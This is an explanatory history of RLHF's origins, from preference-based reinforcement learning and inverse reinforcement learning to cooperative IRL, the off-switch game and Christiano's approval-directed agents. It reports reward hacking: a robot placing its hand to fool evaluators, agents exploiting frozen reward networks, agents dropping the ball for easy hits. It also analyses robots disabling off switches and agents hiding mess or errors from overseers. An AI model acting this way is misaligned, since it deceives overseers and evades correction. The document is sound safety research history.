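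With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also tested it with synthetic comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward. Human comparisons were usually a little less useful than synthetic ones, and at worst half as efficient. Human comparisons worked better than synthetic ones on the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot has to walk, apparently because the contractors were told to favour robots that stood upright.

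With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to a reward later. In the conference version of the paper, they added that the difference might also come from a change in the relative scale of the rewards or from the setting that encourages exploration.

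The seven Atari games were harder. Even with synthetic comparisons, the agents never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Space Invaders or Breakout, though they improved a good deal. Agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic ones. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers thought short clips of the game might be too confusing to judge.

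Enduro was the biggest success. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it gets very little reward to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and an agent trained on their preferences beat one trained on the real score with the same algorithm. This was partly because the algorithm was bad at Enduro, where an older one called DQN had already reached a similar level from the score alone. When the reward was learned from synthetic comparisons, a DQN agent trained by Ibarz and colleagues scored about 1,600, while the 2017 agent scored zero.

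These experiments show that people can pass on a goal through comparisons, but they leave open whether the method works for goals nobody can write down. The games and robot tasks already had reward functions, and the contractors' guides described what to reward. In the BeamRider guide, for instance, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad.

Three further experiments came closer to the intended use. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do a series of backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned from 800 comparisons to run on one leg. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this.

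The paper says it is unclear how to write a reward function for such behaviours, but OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes one for the backflip. The function took two hours to write and multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor based mainly on its height and movement. A programmer could therefore also get the robot to do a backflip, but human feedback took about half the time and produced a more elegant one.

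Five thousand labels took people about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day's computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further, since computing already cost nearly as much as the labeling.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the results for synthetic feedback and ordinary reinforcement learning are averages of three or five runs. Deep reinforcement learning varies a lot from run to run, so small differences between human and synthetic feedback are weak evidence that one works better. For lack of time, one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the eight robot tasks. The researchers also gave all the feedback for the backflip, the one-legged run and the Enduro experiment in driving level with other cars,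 and readers can judge those results only from the videos.

### When the questions stop

Christiano and colleagues used synthetic comparisons to test which parts of the method mattered, removing them one at a time. The most striking failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies.

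An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips probably taught the reward network much more about losing points than about winning them. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no one had judged. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's blog post on the work, explained that the reward network has to extrapolate in such situations. If its estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations. New comparisons correct the error, because people soon see the strange behaviour and prefer the other clip.

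The language-model recipe deals with the same problem by penalising a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Such a penalty would make no sense for an agent that starts out moving at random. The 2017 method relies mostly on continued feedback instead.

New feedback doesn't help if the behaviour fools the person giving it. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because the researchers had noticed the trick, they could fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The example doesn't appear in the paper, but it is more troubling than the Pong rallies because here the reward network had correctly learned what people approved of.

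Other parts of the method helped less consistently. On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random. For the robot tasks, asking for comparisons worked much better than having the network predict numerical scores, but neither was consistently better for Atari. Clips were much more informative than single frames, because people needed a while to understand even a short scene.

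### The 2018 follow-up

Ibarz and colleagues, also from DeepMind and OpenAI, added demonstrations. A human expert played each of nine Atari games, the agent learned to imitate the expert, and then it improved through comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. The later recipe for language models follows the same order. The method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, comparisons alone had produced no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

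They also dropped the ensemble, because choosing questions by disagreement had worked no better than choosing at random and had slowed training. So one of the more distinctive parts of the 2017 method was unnecessary, at least for these games.

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens without continued feedback by freezing reward networks from successful runs and training new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes in the learned reward, so their predicted reward rose sharply while their real scores collapsed. The researchers saw lasting failures of this kind only when they froze the reward.

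Contractors also gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, which did little harm in most games, but some of their deliberate choices did more. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, even though deaths didn't lower the real score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did best by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart.

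### Which parts were new

Christiano and colleagues saw scale as their key contribution. They acknowledged that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as the work of Akrour's group in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" Wilson's.

The Bradley-Terry formula was not new to the field either. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) noted in *Programming by Feedback* that researchers usually modelled a person's errors with either a normal distribution, as Wilson had done, or the Luce-Shepard rule. The 2017 formula is a special case of the Luce-Shepard rule. Akrour's group chose a third model because it was easier to interpret.

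An even closer forerunner appears in the 2017 paper only in lists of related work. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the field's general loop with a program that, as in the 2017 work, didn't need a model of how the world responds to its actions. The probability they assigned to each comparison included the term

1 / (1 + exp(−m × difference in utility))

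which is the Bradley-Terry formula when m equals 1. They gave it only a small weight, however, next to a term that simply counted how many comparisons the reward got right. Their reward was a weighted sum of features, and their comparisons came from a program.

Choosing questions by disagreement also had precedents. In a method called "query by disagreement", Wilson and colleagues drew two plausible policies and asked about them if they would behave differently enough. The 2017 experiment instead used disagreement between reward networks about which clip the person would prefer.

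| Part of the method | Earlier version | 2017 version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall loop | Akrour and colleagues; Wirth and colleagues | The same steps, running in parallel | Inherited |
| Short clips | Wilson and colleagues, with both clips starting from the same state | Clips that start from different states | Adapted |
| Choice formula | A standard option by 2014 | Bradley-Terry, with 10% random answers | Inherited |
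| Choice of questions | Disagreement between policies, or the expected value of an answer | Disagreement between three reward networks | Adapted, and dropped in 2018 |
| Reward function | Mostly weighted sums of features | A neural network that can work from raw pixels | New for learning a reward from comparisons |
| Policy training | Standard methods for small problems | Standard deep reinforcement learning | Taken from another field |
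| Source of comparisons | Usually a formula | Contractors, for up to five hours per task | New at this scale |

Christiano and colleagues instead used whatever clips the agent produced, which removed the need for a simulator that can start from any chosen state. It also avoided the problem that most randomly chosen states in a complicated game can never occur. But the clips were harder to compare, because one might begin in a much better position than the other, so the researchers told the contractors to ignore how the agent had reached its starting position.

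The neural reward function is the most important new part, since it removed the need for an expert to choose features. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that a simpler kind of reward function would have worked for the robot tasks, because their true rewards were simple. The neural version was more necessary for the Atari games, where the input is an image and the older methods had no obvious way to proceed.

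### Whether a larger version is an invention

The NIPS conference has published its reviews of the paper by Christiano and colleagues, and the reviewers disagreed about how much scale mattered. One wanted the paper accepted because the problem was important and the results promising, and expected it to "get a lot of attention". Another called it a trivial extension of existing methods, "without any major difficulties". The third found it sound but incremental, too close to Wirth's 2016 method, and was unenthusiastic if the main advance was "just using a NN to approximate the policy" and moving to harder tasks.

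The reviewers who saw little novelty in the algorithm had a good case. Every component was available by 2016, and combining them was a natural idea. Christiano and colleagues placed their work in a "recent trend" of scaling up reward learning, citing deep-learning versions of inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Others were working on similar methods, and by September 2017 Peter Stone and three co-authors had posted a neural-network version of TAMER.

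But the reviewer who saw no major difficulties underestimated the work involved. Scaling up the earlier methods took more than longer runs on a bigger computer. A changing reward can destabilise the agent, a network trained on few labels can memorise them, and the agent can exploit the network's errors. Ibarz and colleagues list seven ideas that failed to help, including letting the policy and the reward function share parts of one network, which made training unstable.

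It was also unclear beforehand whether hired people's judgements would be good enough. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group and estimated that this took less than ten times as much human time, because clips are much quicker to judge than whole runs. The estimate is rough, since a formula had made most of the earlier judgements. Still, the 2017 experiment measured what people could do, which had previously been a guess, and this was arguably its most valuable result.

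In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk on his research, Akrour (2024) called the 2017 system "one of the first" deep versions of preference-based reinforcement learning and listed the "main concessions" it made to scale up. APRIL searched for the behaviour most worth showing to the person, whereas the 2017 program picked clips from whatever the agent had done. Akrour doubted that this gave enough variety, or that three networks captured the real uncertainty about the reward. He wants to use the approach to advise individual farmers on watering and fertilising their crops. No farmer will answer 500 questions, so the older methods are still better suited to that use.

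Christiano and colleagues took an existing method, replaced the part that had limited it to small problems, and showed that ordinary people could train the resulting system with little feedback. This is a major contribution, and anyone who defines RLHF by its neural reward function can reasonably call it an invention. But it doesn't show that safety researchers came up with the idea of learning a reward from human comparisons and training an agent on it.

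### The reason they gave

The safety motive was public from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues link hard-to-write reward functions to misalignment, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines that far surpass people; the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2016 magazine article "Should we fear supersmart robots?"; and Amodei and Christiano's own *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

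Both companies presented the work as AI safety research when they announced it. OpenAI's post opens by calling the removal of hand-written goals a step "towards building safe AI systems", describes the work as typical of the company's safety team, and invites readers to join that team. Leike and colleagues presented it as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. The press immediately reported it in the same terms, as in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). These statements came more than five years before ChatGPT, so its success can't have prompted them.

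Academic readers could easily treat the paper by Christiano and colleagues as something other than safety research. The conference listed it under robotics, reinforcement learning, control, game playing and preference learning, and none of the three reviews mentions safety. The experiments measure how well agents perform tasks, which a researcher with no interest in safety would also have measured. The link to safety is the argument that a method for teaching agents harmless goals in games could later teach powerful systems what people really want.

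Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their work could be seen as an instance of "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", a framework from university safety research that Russell and three co-authors had proposed in 2016. In this framework, a person and a robot play a game whose purpose is to maximise the person's reward function. In the 2017 experiment, the person's only move was to say which clip was better.

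## Inverse reinforcement learning and safety research in universities

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell were academics at the University of California, Berkeley, studying how to keep powerful machines from pursuing the wrong goals when they proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Their work is the best reason to doubt that "safety" and "academia" were two separate groups, only one of which can deserve credit for RLHF, as people who argue about its origin often assume. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an academic research topic from the late 1990s.

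### Working out a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Russell (1998) posed the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ng and Russell (2000) offered three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and suggested using them to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

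Ng and Russell called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a driver always stays in the middle lane, the reward could be one point per second in that lane, ten points per second, or a penalty for the other two lanes. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every way of driving is then equally good. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it isn't guaranteed to pick the reward the driver really had.

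Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the true reward. They assumed that it was a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the middle lane or following too closely. The total reward that a driver earns then depends only on the weights, w, and on how much of each feature the driver accumulates, μ. If the learner accumulates nearly the same amounts as the expert, it earns nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are:

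|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖, for any w of length 1 or less

If the expert spends 80% of the time in the middle lane and 5% too close to the car in front, and the learner spends 78% and 6%, the distance between the two sets of figures is about 0.022, so the learner's average reward is within 0.022 of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's program reaches a match this close by repeating two steps. It finds weights under which the expert scores higher than every policy the program has produced so far, then trains a new policy on those weights with ordinary reinforcement learning. It stops when the expert no longer scores noticeably higher under any weights.

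The guarantee covers only the conditions in which the expert was driving. Giving a machine the right goal in unfamiliar conditions still requires knowing which of the many possible rewards is correct. Someone must also choose the features, as in most preference-based methods before 2017.

Abbeel and Ng reported that engineers kept adjusting reward functions by hand until a robot behaved properly, and they saw this as a serious barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. They could drive competently but doubted that they could write a reward function for "driving well". In a footnote they suggested that the true one might be "our personal happiness", which there is no practical way to compute from the positions of cars. In 2004, then, academics were already working on goals that nobody can write down, for practical reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

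### Behaviour that nobody can demonstrate

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their reason for not relying on it, because people can't easily demonstrate how to control a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. The first requirement they listed was that a method should work for tasks where people can only "recognize" the right behaviour. The backflip in their 2017 experiment is a good example, since it was performed by a one-legged robot whose movements a person would struggle to demonstrate.

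Comparisons can also settle some questions that demonstrations leave open. A good driver's demonstrations contain no crashes, so they give little idea of how much worse a crash is than a slow journey. A program that collects comparisons can show a person both and ask which is better. But a reward function inferred from people's choices can still be ambiguous, which is partly why Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, a paper on safe reinforcement learning, preferred to train the policy directly on those choices.

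A Berkeley group was working on comparisons at the same time as OpenAI and DeepMind. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues presented *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* at a robotics conference in July 2017, a month after Christiano and colleagues posted their paper. They started from the same problem as Christiano and colleagues. People struggle to demonstrate the motion of a complicated robot arm or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and struggle just as much to give it a numerical score. Their program therefore showed a person two trajectories and asked which was better.

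Sadigh and colleagues' method differs from the 2017 experiment mainly in the source of its questions. Their program constructed new trajectories, subject to the physics of the car and with other moving agents around it, rather than picking clips from an agent's practice. It kept a probability distribution over possible reward functions and searched for the question whose answer would rule out the largest volume of them. In simulated driving, it reached the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct them. The group then tried it on real people.

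Researchers usually submit conference papers months before the conference, so Sadigh and colleagues are very unlikely to have got the idea from the June paper. They described their work as building on label ranking, the branch of preference learning where Cheng's group had also started. Their work is fairly strong evidence that universities would have continued to study learning rewards from comparisons without OpenAI or DeepMind. It is weaker evidence that a university group was about to do this with deep reinforcement learning, because Sadigh and colleagues designed their method to need few questions, while Christiano and colleagues' main problem was an agent that needed hundreds of hours of practice.

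Sadigh later moved to Stanford, where Palan, Landolfi and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). They argued that good demonstrations are hard to get, and that comparisons are a very inefficient way to learn a complicated function because each answer is only a choice between two options. Ibarz and colleagues had combined the two a year earlier, but they imitated the demonstrations instead of inferring a reward from them. Developers of language models also imitate demonstrations.

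This may be why IRL is now nearly absent from accounts of RLHF. Lambert and colleagues observe that there is "little mention" of it in the RLHF literature, although fitting a reward model is a closely related problem. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path by which researchers arrived at a stable method, and they want more work comparing IRL and RLHF. Their explanation is plausible, because Christiano and colleagues cited Ng and Russell as an alternative that wouldn't work for their tasks, and researchers who built on the 2017 method had no need to revisit IRL. Safety researchers outside language modelling remembered the connection better. Frye and Feige describe learning from human input without a trusted reward as an old idea, and cite Russell's 1998 abstract and his paper with Ng.

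### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two flaws in using plain inverse reinforcement learning to give a machine human values. One, which is easy to fix, is that the machine adopts the person's goals as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself, when its goal should be to get the person what the person wants.

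The other flaw is that IRL assumes the person carries out the task as efficiently as possible, as though no robot were there. Somebody who is teaching will slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described the problem as a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the players' actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates it by watching the human.

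In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot can tell only that the human prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own output is worth 0.02 points less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. When both play optimally, the human makes one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

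Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea on a grid, where a simulated demonstrator steered a robot and the robot had to infer which areas were valuable. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teacher who took account of what the robot would learn also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the teacher's demonstrations did better than the expert's on every measure. No human took part in the experiment. The paper's main mathematical result, which makes the best pair of strategies much easier to compute, also assumes that the two players can agree on a plan in advance, an assumption the researchers called infeasible in reality.

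Christiano and colleagues correctly remarked that their setting could be seen as an instance of this game, but that doesn't explain much about their algorithm. Their contractors knew nothing about how the program learned, so they couldn't teach strategically. The program treated each answer as the output of a fixed formula with some random errors, which is close to the assumption the Berkeley group wanted to drop. The one similarity is that the 2017 agents were trained on the average of three reward networks, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that a robot that will get no more information should act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. But Christiano and colleagues listed the three networks among the modifications that had helped in early experiments. Their reference to cooperative IRL is better evidence that the two groups were working on the same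 problem than that Christiano and colleagues borrowed the Berkeley group's method.

### The off-switch game

Later in 2016, the same four researchers used the framework to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, as Russell had put it, so almost any fixed goal gives it a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot has a plan whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know for sure. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. The advantage of waiting is

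Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average over the robot's estimates of U, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan of value U go ahead.

Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 3 points and a 20% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 1.4 points on average. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 2.4, because the human allows the plan if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. The robot therefore does better by not disabling its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds for any robot that is unsure whether its plan is good or bad, provided that the human is rational.

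But people make mistakes. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, waiting is worth 1.38, and the robot does slightly better by ignoring the switch. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting even for a human who never makes mistakes, and does worse by waiting for one who might. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off. They also found that a robot produces less value if it is made more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

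Others have since extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes the robot's estimate comes from a machine-learning model trained on people's stated preferences, which is closer to RLHF. Its main lesson for designers is that a model with no measure of its own uncertainty may lead the robot to disable the switch.

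The standard reward model for language models is of that kind, because it gives each answer a single score with no margin of error. Even in the 2017 experiment, the disagreement between the three networks affected only the choice of questions. RLHF shares the Berkeley programme's idea that a machine should learn its goal from people. Russell's group thought such a machine would be safe to correct if it remained unsure of the goal and acted accordingly, but RLHF leaves out that uncertainty.

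### Who paid and who worked where

Berkeley launched a research centre led by Russell in August 2016. The new Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The centre's other investigators included Abbeel, Dragan, and computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan.

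Open Philanthropy (2016) said it wanted to develop AI safety as a field, and expected a well-funded centre at a major university to "solidify the place of this work" within mainstream AI research. It considered Russell "more focused on reducing potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology; $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. But Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce such a centre without substantial new money, and knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

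Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures (2021), a foundation that works with it. Open Philanthropy also spent $17,000 on publicity for Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

The papers' acknowledgements show the same mixture. The work on cooperative IRL had support from DARPA, the Future of Life Institute, the new centre and an industry-linked driving laboratory at Berkeley, and Hadfield-Menell held a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. The off-switch paper also names Open Philanthropy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* began at a workshop in a series backed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and a public research council partly funded the work.

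Researchers also moved between universities and AI labs. The off-switch paper lists Abbeel, who had worked on IRL with Ng at Stanford in 2004, at both Berkeley and OpenAI. When Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and the other four authors worked at Google and OpenAI. A year later, Christiano was at OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses cooperative IRL as one possible way to stop an agent from doing unintended damage, but describes practical systems of that kind as a long way off.

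### Whether Berkeley settles the question

The history of RLHF can't be divided into work by safety researchers and work by academics, because Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell were both. They held university posts, published at ordinary machine-learning conferences and took money from the military. They also cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and opened the cooperative IRL paper with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with the wrong purpose. Their stated reasons, as mixed as those of Christiano and colleagues, were the long-term relationship between AI and humanity and the design of usable cars and personal assistants.

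But the overlap at Russell's centre doesn't weaken the better version of the academic account, which is that academics with concerns other than safety invented the method. The basic algorithm of the 2017 experiment came from Akrour's group, not from Berkeley, and the group's early papers show no sign of a safety motive.

By 2016, Berkeley could not show what universities would have done without the AI safety community, because its researchers had too much contact with that community. The contact probably goes back to about 2014, when the Future of Life Institute began its work. Russell sat on the institute's science advisory board and told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that the institute had funded the group's earlier research. In the same statement, he borrowed Bostrom's description of the problem as "the essential task of our age".

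Academic research also influenced the AI safety community. Russell had posed the IRL problem long before any of these grants, and Christiano and colleagues cited his article on "supersmart robots" as one of their reasons for concern. Russell could probably have gone on studying IRL with money from DARPA and Leverhulme. The safety funders' clearest contribution was the centre, with its students and its concentration on risk. Much of that would not have existed without the AI safety community.

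The work by Sadigh and colleagues is closer to a control, since they justified their method with applications in robotics and driving. But Dragan, a co-author, had also helped write the papers on cooperative IRL and the off switch. The earlier work on IRL is cleaner evidence. It shows that academics with practical aims were trying to learn rewards from people more than a decade before Open Philanthropy funded a centre. However, they were learning from demonstrations, while the 2017 experiment depended on comparisons.

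## Safety reasons written down between 2014 and 2018

Paul Christiano was writing about training machines on human approval by 2014, three years before the experiment with Atari games and simulated robots and eight years before ChatGPT. He published his ideas in informal posts on what he called AI control, the problem of getting capable AI systems to do what people want. These posts and the papers he and his collaborators wrote up to 2018 are the best evidence of why they did the work.

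### An agent without a goal of its own

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano observed that most thinking about AI safety started from machines that pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable to people. He suggested dropping the goal. His imaginary agent, Arthur, estimates how highly its overseer, a man named Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The two designs choose an action a by different rules:

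approval-directed: maximise E[Hugh's rating of a]

goal-directed: maximise E[value of everything that follows from a]

Here E is an average over the possibilities as the agent sees them. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best. If the winning move is too deep for Hugh to appreciate, Arthur won't play it. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by Hugh's judgement or Arthur's own ability, whichever is worse.

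Christiano thought this limit was acceptable because the rating is hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say if he had hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants, so the real Hugh doesn't have to do that work. Hugh could also rate much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program explores, and a system that makes billions of these decisions could be much smarter than he is. An approval-directed agent could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor. Christiano gave this last idea only a few lines in 2014, but the proposals of 2018 depend on it.

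One example in the post comes from Christiano's own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, using a simple rule that worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could also have determined when to ask him for more labels. The 2017 experiment also used a model of a person's choices and a way to decide when to ask for more of them, but Christiano's example involves no reinforcement learning.

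### Why he thought it safer

Christiano's case was largely about what happens when designers make mistakes. A capable machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since people would correct it if they knew. By contrast, if Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, then Arthur, the machine guided by his ratings, does half-hearted work, and Hugh soon notices.

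He also worried about irreversible decisions. A machine might never correct a wrong goal or a flaw in how it reasons about probability. An approval-directed agent can change its own reasoning, its design or even its overseer if the current overseer approves. Hugh doesn't have to decide in advance what he wants in every situation, and nobody has to define an overseer wise enough to judge the whole future of the universe. People could start with simple agents and overseers and improve both together.

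These arguments are reasonable if Arthur works as described, but they depend on it never treating a high rating as a goal to pursue by any available means. Christiano raised most of the objections himself.

### Mistaken and manipulated approval

Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating will tend to find and take such actions. Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would look for a flaw in Hugh's judgement only if Hugh approved of looking for one. He thought the most important question to follow up was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without its internal steps becoming goal-directed again. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

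Hugh can also cause trouble if his ratings don't reflect how bad each mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for needless caution and 0 for driving into the river, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99 but staying put has at least 0.995, so Arthur stays put.

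Manipulation is harder to deal with. If Arthur learns what Hugh approves of from examples, somebody else might enter fraudulent ones. Arthur might act on them as soon as it expects them to appear, and in the worst case its own actions might give the fraudster the opportunity. Christiano felt "less comfortable" with learning from examples, the method used in the 2017 experiment, than with a system that could answer questions in ordinary language. He wouldn't have used learning from examples where the stakes were high.

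He also warned about any search that treats agents as black boxes and selects them by their measured behaviour. An agent that earns approval in tests may not seek it elsewhere, just as evolution selected people for having descendants without making them reliably want as many as possible. He thought such a search would be worrying under any approach to AI safety, but was unlikely to be used to build a whole agent. Deep reinforcement learning looks much like such a search, since it adjusts a neural network until it scores well.

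About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano restated the rule as picking the action that the operator would consider good "upon reflection". He said that its advantages and problems had become much clearer.

### From ideal approval to scarce feedback

Other posts by Christiano turned approval into a set of machine-learning problems. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, he proposed working on AI control through reinforcement learning. He argued that researchers should assume they can train a system to do a task well if they can give feedback on its performance, and should avoid strong assumptions about what happens inside the system.

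The obstacle was that reinforcement learning uses far more rewards than a person can supply. In *Efficient feedback*, he discussed two remedies, asking people only about the most informative cases and combining their answers with other data. He described both as standard research problems in machine learning. He cared about them because training methods differ in how much human involvement they need, and he thought more involvement was generally better for control. More efficient feedback would make it practical for developers to use the more closely supervised methods.

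Even unlimited feedback might not be enough to make an agent behave well. Christiano took up this problem in a post on "reward engineering", a term he borrowed from the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey. He assumed an evaluator who is smarter than the agent and has unlimited time, and asked how this evaluator should assign rewards so that the agent earns the most by behaving well. The obvious method is to rate the agent's behaviour or compare two examples of it.

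An agent asked to draw an original picture might instead copy an existing one with a few changes. Copying requires looking at one picture, but detecting the copy could mean checking every picture in the world, so even an evaluator smarter than the agent could miss it. Christiano suggested letting the evaluator see how the agent had arrived at the picture, or training the agent to explain itself. But an agent trained to get high ratings has an incentive to leave out whatever would lower them. Christiano thought people were unlikely to be able to train robustly beneficial reinforcement learning agents unless someone could solve the reward engineering problem.

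A 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for this post and supported his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### Scalable oversight in 2016

Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem that thorough human evaluation takes too long to repeat throughout training. In their example of an office-cleaning robot, the ideal reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training run. If the reward instead depends on something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, the robot may learn to hide the mess.

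"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but has to perform well on all of them. According to a footnote, which links to Christiano's blog, the discussion "draws heavily" on an informal essay by one of the paper's authors. The safety argument is that if rare but thorough inspections determine the real reward, the robot gains nothing by sweeping dirt under the rug, because this makes the user look pleased without improving the inspection result. The robot might even do better by being open about its work, because it could then learn more from the user's reactions, which are easier to collect than inspection results.

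The first method they listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever nobody had supplied one. They thought this might be "eminently feasible", since existing algorithms fitted something similar. For a version with direct human feedback, they cited *Active Reward Learning*, a 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues. They suggested starting with experiments on simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes. They then proposed Atari games with a few well-chosen questions about the score, followed by a task with a more complex reward, perhaps robot locomotion, where a human could supply the rewards directly.

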